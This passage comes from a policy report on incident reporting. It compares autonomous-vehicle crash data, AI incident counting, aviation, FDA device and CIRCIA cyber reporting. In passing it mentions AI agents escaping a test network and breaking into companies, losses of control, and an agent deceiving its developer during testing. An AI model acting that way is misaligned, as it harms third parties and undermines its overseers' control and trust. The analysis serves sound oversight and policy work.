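Two findings hold under every definition Jang tried. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. The same is true of single-vehicle crashes, with a ratio between 0.19 and 0.56. The first finding is less secure, because the fixed fields can't be used to check directly whether the model identified these turns correctly.

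These are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often anyone crashes. If ADS vehicles had as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers but three times as many of every other type, single-vehicle crashes would make up a smaller share of ADS crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

### Why the miles matter

NHTSA does not collect the mileage needed to turn crash counts into rates. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, while its competitors publish few figures or none, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo.

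The crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The number of crashes rose from 16 to 47, but the distance travelled rose faster, from 9.1 million miles to 40.0 million. The fall in the rate could be due to chance. If the true rate had been the same in both years, there would still have been about an 11% chance of at least 16 of the 63 crashes happening in 2023.

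Over the whole period, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its size depends partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report.

The choice of threshold changes the crash rate severalfold. Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an earlier paper about insurance, compares 648 Waymo crashes from the same federal database with 116 million miles of driving. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles, more than four times the figure from Teoh and colleagues. The two studies cover different periods, but most of the gap is probably due to Jang's inclusion of minor crashes. A journalist who compared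 5.6 with the human rate of 4.06 would conclude that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

The mileage figures used to calculate crash rates can also shift abruptly. The official mileage of human drivers in Phoenix, excluding motorways, fell by 18% between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashes barely changed, so their crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. In San Francisco the recorded mileage jumped and the rate fell. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage, and found that these shifts made no substantive difference to their results. An analysis of Phoenix in 2024 alone could still be badly misleading.

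Miles are also a poor denominator for injuries, because some cars drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between ADS vehicles and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. A fairer comparison would divide injuries by the miles people travelled, but Waymo does not publish separate mileage for trips with passengers.

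Researchers can sometimes estimate exposure without mileage by counting how often other vehicles hit a given type of vehicle. This works if those hits depend mostly on how much that type is on the road. In severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. If driverless cars brake abruptly and this makes others run into them, the method makes them look safer than they are. But Teoh and colleagues, who did use mileage, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, although that figure is based on only two crashes.

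This method would be misleading if applied to all reports since the amendment, because the $1,000 rule mainly removes crashes in which another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle. In the sample of 736 crashes, the ADS vehicle hit the other vehicle in 68, or 9%, and did not in 665. If the new rule had removed half of those 665, the 9% share would have risen to 17% with no change in how the vehicles drove. Jang largely avoids this problem by including only severe crashes, which companies still have to report.

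### Monitoring and comparison need different data

Lin and colleagues argue that regulators collect incident reports to detect problems, and that people then misuse the reports to rank systems. Their paper, which contains no new crash rates, sets out what a fair comparison needs besides a denominator, including similar operating conditions and a shared definition of the event. For example, Waymo's cars did not carry passengers without a driver on motorways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers had to remove motorways from the figures for human drivers too.

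Lin and colleagues also point out that the company usually has the best evidence and an interest in the result. Only Waymo knows how far its driverless cars drove, so even independent researchers depend on its figures. Many such studies would be impossible without the companies, so Lin and colleagues want companies to disclose how they collect and define the data, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can.

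Espeland's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a February 2026 NHTSA staff presentation, uses the crash reports but includes the caveat that "no safety claims are being made".

The amendment may even help comparisons with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the 736 crashes they studied were too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Reading crash narratives to remove such cases takes a long time, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. A property damage minimum for reporting could spare them much of this work. IIHS is less certain of this, because nobody has shown that the new criteria match what human drivers report. It suggested a simpler procedure for minor crashes if NHTSA still wants them for finding defects, which would keep them in the count at less cost to companies.

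The table shows which questions the data can answer across the break.

| Question | Can the data answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Are companies reporting more Level 2 crashes that set off an air bag? | Yes | Both versions of the rule cover them, and the old form had a field for air bags |
| Are Level 2 tow-aways becoming more common? | Not after June 2025 | Companies no longer report those without a more serious outcome |
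| Are minor ADS crashes becoming more common? | No | The old form did not record whether damage exceeded $1,000 |
| Are ADS crashes becoming more severe? | Partly | The answer must not depend on tows of the ADS vehicle |
| Did Waymo's driverless cars crash less per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024? | Yes, in the areas studied | Waymo publishes its mileage, and all these crashes happened before the amendment |
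| Which manufacturer has the safest Level 2 system? | No, before or after | Companies do not report mileage and learn of different shares of their crashes |
| Does a particular fault keep recurring? | Often | A few detailed reports can be enough, if the company has not redacted them |

### Press reports as a source of trends

When official reports become scarcer, databases built from press coverage might serve as a substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for automated vehicles by comparing California's collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. California requires companies testing these vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

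The two series barely tracked each other. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it only to 0.199. The researchers also used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74. Still, only a very large correction would produce good agreement.

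The press-based series also lacked three of the five abrupt changes that a statistical method detected in the state's reports. One of the three, in mid-2023, probably reflects Cruise's suspension of its service.

Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while the rate per mile declined, and they attribute the incidents to growing use. But the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

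Abraham and colleagues propose an alternative from public health. Epidemiologists rarely know the true number of infections, so they correct for delays and changes in testing, then judge which phase an outbreak has reached. Under the proposal, expert panels would do the same for AI incidents. A panel could conclude that a type of harm is spreading without claiming to know the exact rate. By reading the individual press stories about automated vehicles, the researchers identified when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise withdrew, which the monthly counts had not shown.

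They also tried the method on deepfakes, for which no official count exists. To estimate use, they counted the users who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. After adjusting for estimated use and media attention, they found a lasting rise in incidents from March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The result held when they varied the weighting and other settings, but all these checks relied on bookmarks, which don't measure how many fakes people made with a tool. The researchers also used judgement in labelling the recent period. Under the six-phase rules it was "endemic mitigated", but they preferred "endemic unmitigated" because nobody had shown that an outside intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. They did find a significant fall in risk after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but that was before the lasting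 rise began.

Phases can therefore help a government decide where to look, but they are too coarse to show whether a new safeguard reduced harm by 20%. They also work better with mandatory reports, because without the state's collision reports no one could have discovered how poorly the press-based series performed.

### What counts as one AI incident

Car crash data has a natural unit, because two people who see a crash will usually agree that it was one crash. Incidents involving AI agents have no such unit. If a single flaw leads 300 copies of an agent to leave a test network and break into four companies, the developer could report one incident (the flaw), four (the victims) or 300 (the agents). Anthropic's visa-form case could be counted as one failure, two episodes (in May and August) or 20 applications.

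Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's unsolved problems. They ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that many organisations use. No answer suits every purpose. Counting flaws helps engineers decide what to fix, whereas counting victims gives a better idea of the harm. But if a developer counts flaws one year and agents the next, its total could rise from one to 300 with no change in its systems. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, since OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control and Anthropic's four break-ins may be counted in different units.

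The choice of what to count also affects statistical tests. Most tests for a trend assume that events happen independently, which is roughly true of crashes on different streets. Reports from 300 agents with the same flaw are not independent. Together they contain little more information about the general risk than one report would, but a standard test would treat them as overwhelming evidence of a trend. A form that asked separately for the number of flaws, agents and victims would let analysts choose later which to count.

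### No equivalent of miles

None of the AI reporting laws requires developers to report how much their systems run, and it isn't obvious which measure of use developers should report. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks in each of two years, with 10 incidents in the first year and 30 in the second. The number of incidents per task has tripled. But if the average task took 10 minutes in the first year and an hour in the second, the agents ran for about 167,000 hours and then a million hours, so incidents per 100,000 hours fell from six to three.

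Both figures are correct, and a developer free to choose would probably publish the second. Hours are probably the better measure for agents that work alone for long periods, but an hour of editing text offline carries less risk than one with access to the internet and a set of passwords. Motorway and city miles present a similar problem. A useful denominator would at least separate testing from public use, and agents with live internet access from those without it.

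Jang's method compares types of incident instead of rates, so it would not need a denominator. Officials could ask, for example, whether leaked passwords contributed to a larger share of incidents than before. But the method requires either categories on the form or narratives that mention the relevant facts, and California's "short and plain statement" does not guarantee either.

### Few reports and several definitions

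High thresholds make all these problems worse. Suppose California receives an average of four reports a year, and better safeguards then halve the risk while use stays the same. The average would fall to two, but there would be a more than 25% chance that the count in the year after the improvement was no lower than in the year before. If the average fell from 40 to 20, that chance would be less than 1%. A state with four reports a year would need many years of data to confirm an improvement that it could detect in two years under a broader rule.

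Adding up reports from several jurisdictions would give larger numbers, but the definitions differ. An escape that injures nobody might appear in the EU's figures and not in California's, while a death could appear in both. The total would omit some events and count others twice. The crash data have an incident number that links different companies' reports of the same crash. Jang found that it linked hundreds of such reports and missed only five pairs, although Teoh and colleagues thought it did not work across companies. The AI laws described earlier do not require California, New York and the EU to give the same event a common number.

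The systems also change quickly. Jang's paper on insurance points out that each software release abruptly changes the risk an insurer covers, so Waymo's mid-2024 system was not the same risk as its mid-2023 system. Developers replace AI models at least as often. If a company's incidents fall from one year to the next, the new model may be safer, or the company may have given it less dangerous work. An analyst would have to compare incidents and use for each version to tell which explanation is right, and California's form has no question about the version.

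## What other industries' reporting systems show

A high reporting threshold loses less information if people report less serious incidents through another channel. Pilots and other aviation staff in the US have reported this way for half a century. Most railway companies did not join a scheme based on the aviation one, and AI developers may be equally reluctant.

### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim used a set of starting articles to pick nine US industries where failures endanger people and reporting is well established: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew seven design dimensions from research on these industries and on AI governance, then classified selected reporting systems from each industry. The table applies the dimensions to NASA's aviation reporting scheme and to California's SB 53.

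| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation scheme | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Elements of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
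| How far the danger went | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Includes hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes it | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings about hazards | Sharing among officials and a yearly summary |

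Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting, so their study shows how such systems work but not whether reporting made the industries safer. They also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs.

Mandatory duties in these industries generally cover severe harm, so California's high threshold is not unusual. But Wei and Heim conclude that regulators and industry may learn too little from mandatory reporting alone, since severe events are rare and knowledge of lesser ones is scattered among many people. Voluntary channels can gather that knowledge. The nearest US equivalent for frontier AI is the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026.

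Near-miss reporting schemes are usually voluntary, though a government could make them mandatory. They often use the same channel as reports of harm. Researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

Mandatory duties also need precise wording. When NHTSA's rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled its cars over the same problems NHTSA had raised. California makes deception reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leaves AI developers similar room for argument.

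### What aviation gains and loses by protecting reporters

EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting of aviation incidents, and provides for de-identifying reports and protecting the people who make them. The US spreads these functions over several schemes. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. NASA runs the best-known voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

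Wei and Heim credit the success of ASRS to three features besides NASA's lack of power over airlines. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the scheme. Between 1975 and 2023, ASRS received over two million reports, an average of about 42,000 a year, and some described hazards that no other source had revealed.

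The protection limits how reports can be used. Once NASA has removed the identifying details, an investigator cannot go back to the pilot with a new question, and a regulator cannot use the report to hold an airline responsible. In fully anonymous schemes, where only the reporter ever knows who wrote the report, reports may also be less reliable, and follow-up can be impossible.

Stronger protection can also distort trends. If it led staff to report 30% of near misses instead of 20%, the number of reports would rise by half even if flying were no more dangerous.

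Aviation has one of the few good estimates of *p*, the share of events that people report. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Because *p* is so high, the count would rise by at most a tenth if people reported every collision, so changes in their willingness to report can hide little about how often collisions happen.

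The same design failed on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. NASA's independence was evidently not enough to make the scheme work without the industry's support.

### The device reports that outsiders could not see

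The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) narrowed its reporting differently, by letting some medical device makers file summaries instead of individual reports. For most of two decades, the public could not read these summaries.

The FDA depends heavily on device makers, which by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite submit 90% of the reports in its central database because the law requires them to. But from 1997, the alternative summary reporting programme let a maker ask for an exemption for complications that doctors already knew about and send the FDA a quarterly summary instead. The FDA granted 108 exemptions, according to *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* by Shuren, then head of its device centre. He defends the programme as an efficient way to review familiar problems that left staff more time for new ones.

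Doctors and researchers look for dangerous devices in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a US news service, revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 had gone into an internal FDA collection instead of appearing individually in MAUDE. The programme that allowed this covered about 100 devices, including surgical staplers and ventilators. Makers still had to report deaths publicly, but they could include serious injuries in the internal summaries. Kaiser Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* notes that even specialists who investigate device failures, and a recent head of the FDA, had not known the programme existed.

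The FDA had made part of the data visible in 2017, when it began to require a "companion" report in MAUDE giving the total number of events in each summary. This helped only readers who knew to look for the total. If a device caused 400 known complications in a quarter, MAUDE would contain one report that listed 400 events. A competitor without an exemption would file 400 separate reports for as many complications, and anyone who counted reports would think its device was far more dangerous.

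By 2019 only 13 makers still had exemptions, for dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. The FDA revoked them and published the old data that June (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). The release contained more than six million reports from 1999 to 2019, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* by ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists. ICIJ had found in 2018 that breast implant makers had reported thousands of apparent injuries in summaries. After further disclosures by the FDA, that number passed 350,000.

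These figures show how much outsiders had missed, but not how many injuries individual reports would have prevented. Shuren cautions that device reports can be incomplete, duplicated or unverified. Still, even a well-known complication can become more common, and a surgeon choosing between two implants needs to know how often each one fails.

The FDA still accepts some summaries. Under a newer voluntary programme, makers can summarise certain malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries appear in MAUDE and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. The FDA can also demand individual reports when it needs them. An AI regulator could treat near misses the same way, as long as it published the totals and explained how to read them.

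### The unfinished US rule on cyber incidents

Industry has put pressure on the reporting duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) before the duty has begun. Congress passed the act in March 2022. It requires organisations to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents the duty covers.

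CISA's proposal was broad. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would cover any organisation in 16 sectors, from energy to healthcare, that is too large to count as a small business or that meets a criterion specific to its sector. An incident would be reportable if it caused any one of four things:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
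- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant disruption of operations;
- a significant compromise through a third party.

The affected computers need not be part of any critical infrastructure.

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, about two reports for every three organisations. It estimated the cost at $1.2 billion for the government and $1.4 billion for industry, or about $4,400 per organisation over the 11 years. The largest part of industry's cost is the time organisations need to understand the rule, whether or not they ever have an incident. Raising the threshold for reportable incidents would therefore save less than covering fewer organisations.

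Before CISA wrote its proposal, many companies and trade groups had asked for a high reporting threshold. Some wanted to report only confirmed incidents, and others only those that caused actual harm or affected critical functions. But the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the power grid, warned that a narrow definition could leave CISA with an incomplete picture.

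Objections continued after the proposal. Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 CISA invited comments on "refining the scope and burden" of the rule. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers at the town halls in June wanted CISA to stop covering organisations merely because of their size. Others warned that collected reports on companies' defences and unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. CISA promised no changes, but it repeatedly asked critics for exact wording and seemed open to asking for less information in each report.

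Companies also complained about duplicate reports. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies. CIRCIA lets an organisation skip the report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar timeframe, and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. The proposal named no existing requirement that qualifies. CIRCIA's exception is better for statistics than California's because CISA still receives the information, while California might not.

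The law required a final rule by October 2025. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reports that the date slipped to May 2026 and that officials planned to adjust the process after the industry backlash. CISA then also missed a September target. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until CISA publishes the text, nobody outside government can tell how much the objections narrowed it, but they have coincided with a long delay. More than four years after Congress passed the law, CISA has received no mandatory reports under it.

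Meanwhile, CISA made its existing form, which is voluntary for most organisations, more detailed. Since 9 November the form has asked whether an incident involved malware, deception of staff, hacking or an insider. It also uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can compare reports and connect attacks that seem unrelated. The added detail can make voluntary reports more useful, but CISA still cannot tell from them how many organisations did not report incidents.

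### Whether too many reports hide the important ones

The best argument for a narrow duty is that if the authority's staff have to read thousands of trivial reports, they may get to an important one too late, so a duty that brings in more reports could leave the public less safe. Shuren made a similar case for the FDA's summaries, and NHTSA made one when it stopped collecting reports of minor crashes.

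CISA rejected this argument in its 2024 proposal. It accepted that beyond some point, more reports would add little, but it expected to handle large numbers of them with technology and better procedures. It was more worried about receiving too few reports to identify trends and give early warnings.

Both sides rely more on expectation than on measurement. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can swamp a reporting system, but they give no figure for where that happens. Shuren's statement does not say how many hours the summaries saved, or whether they helped the FDA find any new danger sooner. ASRS's record is some evidence against the fear of overload, since NASA has handled tens of thousands of reports a year and still issued hazard warnings. But NASA does not have to decide whether each report calls for a penalty or a recall, and making those decisions would take longer.

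How much overload matters depends on whether staff can sort the reports before reading them. Suppose an authority receives 50 reports of serious harm and 15,000 of near misses in a year, and its staff can study 1,500 closely. If they choose at random, they will read about a tenth of the reports and find about five of the 50 serious ones. Now suppose the form has a field for severity, and reporters mark 90% of the serious cases as serious, but also 5% of the near misses. Staff could then study all 795 marked reports (45 + 750) and would find 45 of the 50 serious ones.

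The numbers are invented, but they show why an authority worried about receiving too many reports should hesitate to remove fields from its form. California's form has no field for severity, so officials would have to read every description to find the worst cases. This will hardly matter unless the state lowers its reporting threshold, because it is likely to receive only a few reports a year.

Overload also affects the people who report. Wei and Heim note that a heavy burden can discourage them from filing, so a long form may bring in fewer reports even if it produces excellent data about each incident. A short branching form like the one Longpre and colleagues designed would limit this risk.

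### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CISA expects reports from hundreds of thousands of organisations, while only a few companies train frontier models. Having so few developers weakens the argument about overload, because a small office could know them all personally. It also makes anonymity harder to preserve, as with California's yearly summary. The anonymised findings that CIRCIA requires CISA to publish every quarter are less likely to identify anyone, because a reader would struggle to pick out one hospital among thousands.

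An organisation that reports under CIRCIA is usually the victim of an attack, so it seems fair that regulators may not punish it based on what it reports. But when an AI agent breaks into another company, the developer that files the report is responsible for the agent. The same rule would then protect a developer that may have been careless, and GovAI's proposed safe harbours have the same problem.

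In other industries, outsiders witness many failures. Air traffic staff see aircraft hit birds, and doctors see implants fail, so they can report what an airline or a manufacturer leaves out. If an AI agent deceives its developer during an internal test, outsiders can learn of it only from the developer's employees or logs. A confidential channel for those employees would be the closest match to ASRS. But the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and a member of a small research team may be easy to identify. Competition could also make companies less willing to share technical details, since details that help others avoid an accident may also help them build a rival model.

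AI products also change faster. The FDA could call a complication well known because doctors had seen it many times in much the same device, but an AI developer may replace its model before anyone has learned how often it fails. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents combine tools, data and other agents as they work, so the conditions that cause an incident may never have existed during testing. Repairs are also less certain. A software company can often close a security hole with a patch, but AI models fail probabilistically, and a change may make a failure rarer without eliminating it.

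Aviation also has an investigator with a standing mandate, the National Transportation Safety Board. The board is insulated from politics and cannot regulate airlines. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim report that companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident. No equivalent body investigates AI incidents. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face breach only on OpenAI's terms.
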